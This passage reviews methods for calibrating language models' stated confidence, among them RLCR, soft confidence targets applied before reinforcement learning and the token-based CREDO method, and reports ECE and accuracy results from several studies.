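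On HotpotQA, ECE was 3 percent with RLCR and 37 percent with training on correctness alone. RLCR lowered accuracy slightly, from 63.0 to 62.1 percent. On six other datasets, average ECE was 21 percent with RLCR and 46 percent without it. Other groups disagree about whether RLCR lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B reached 65.8 percent on chemistry with RLCR and 74.5 percent with GRPO. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found no loss of average accuracy with the same model.

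Before reinforcement learning, the three models that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested stated less than 50 percent confidence in fewer than 5 percent of responses. RLCR can reinforce only the confidence levels that a model states during training, so low ones remain rare. After this training, accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average stated confidence was less than 10 points lower.

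Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on soft confidence targets before RLCR. The target for each response is halfway between its correctness, 0 or 1, and the model's success rate on the question. If the model solves a question 60 percent of the time, right responses get a target of 80 percent and wrong ones 30 percent. Averaged over all responses, the targets still come to 60 percent, whereas label smoothing would shift the average towards 50 percent. This step cut RLCR's ECE from 14.5 to 8.6 percent on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 percent on other tasks.

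The targets are unbiased only when the model has no information about the particular response. If it can recognise a kind of response that is right 90 percent of the time on that question, the average target for those responses is about 75 percent, halfway between 90 and 60. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, derive this bias for a similar target in their method, CREDO, and accept it to reduce noise.

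CREDO reads confidence from the probabilities of two reserved tokens instead of generating a number. One token stands for high confidence and the other for low, and their relative probability is measured after the model has answered. Because this is an ordinary output probability, developers can train it directly with squared error. On mathematics, CREDO had an ECE of 9.4 percent in one run, compared with an average of 15.9 percent for RLCR.

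Fan and colleagues also show that a model loses information when it writes its confidence as a single number. For models trained to state confidence as text, they replaced the written number with an average over the digits the model might have written. After GRPO training on mathematics, this raised the share of pairs in which a right answer ranked above a wrong one from 78 to 86 percent, but ECE hardly changed. A user who receives only the text can't see the model's distribution over possible numbers, or CREDO's two token probabilities.
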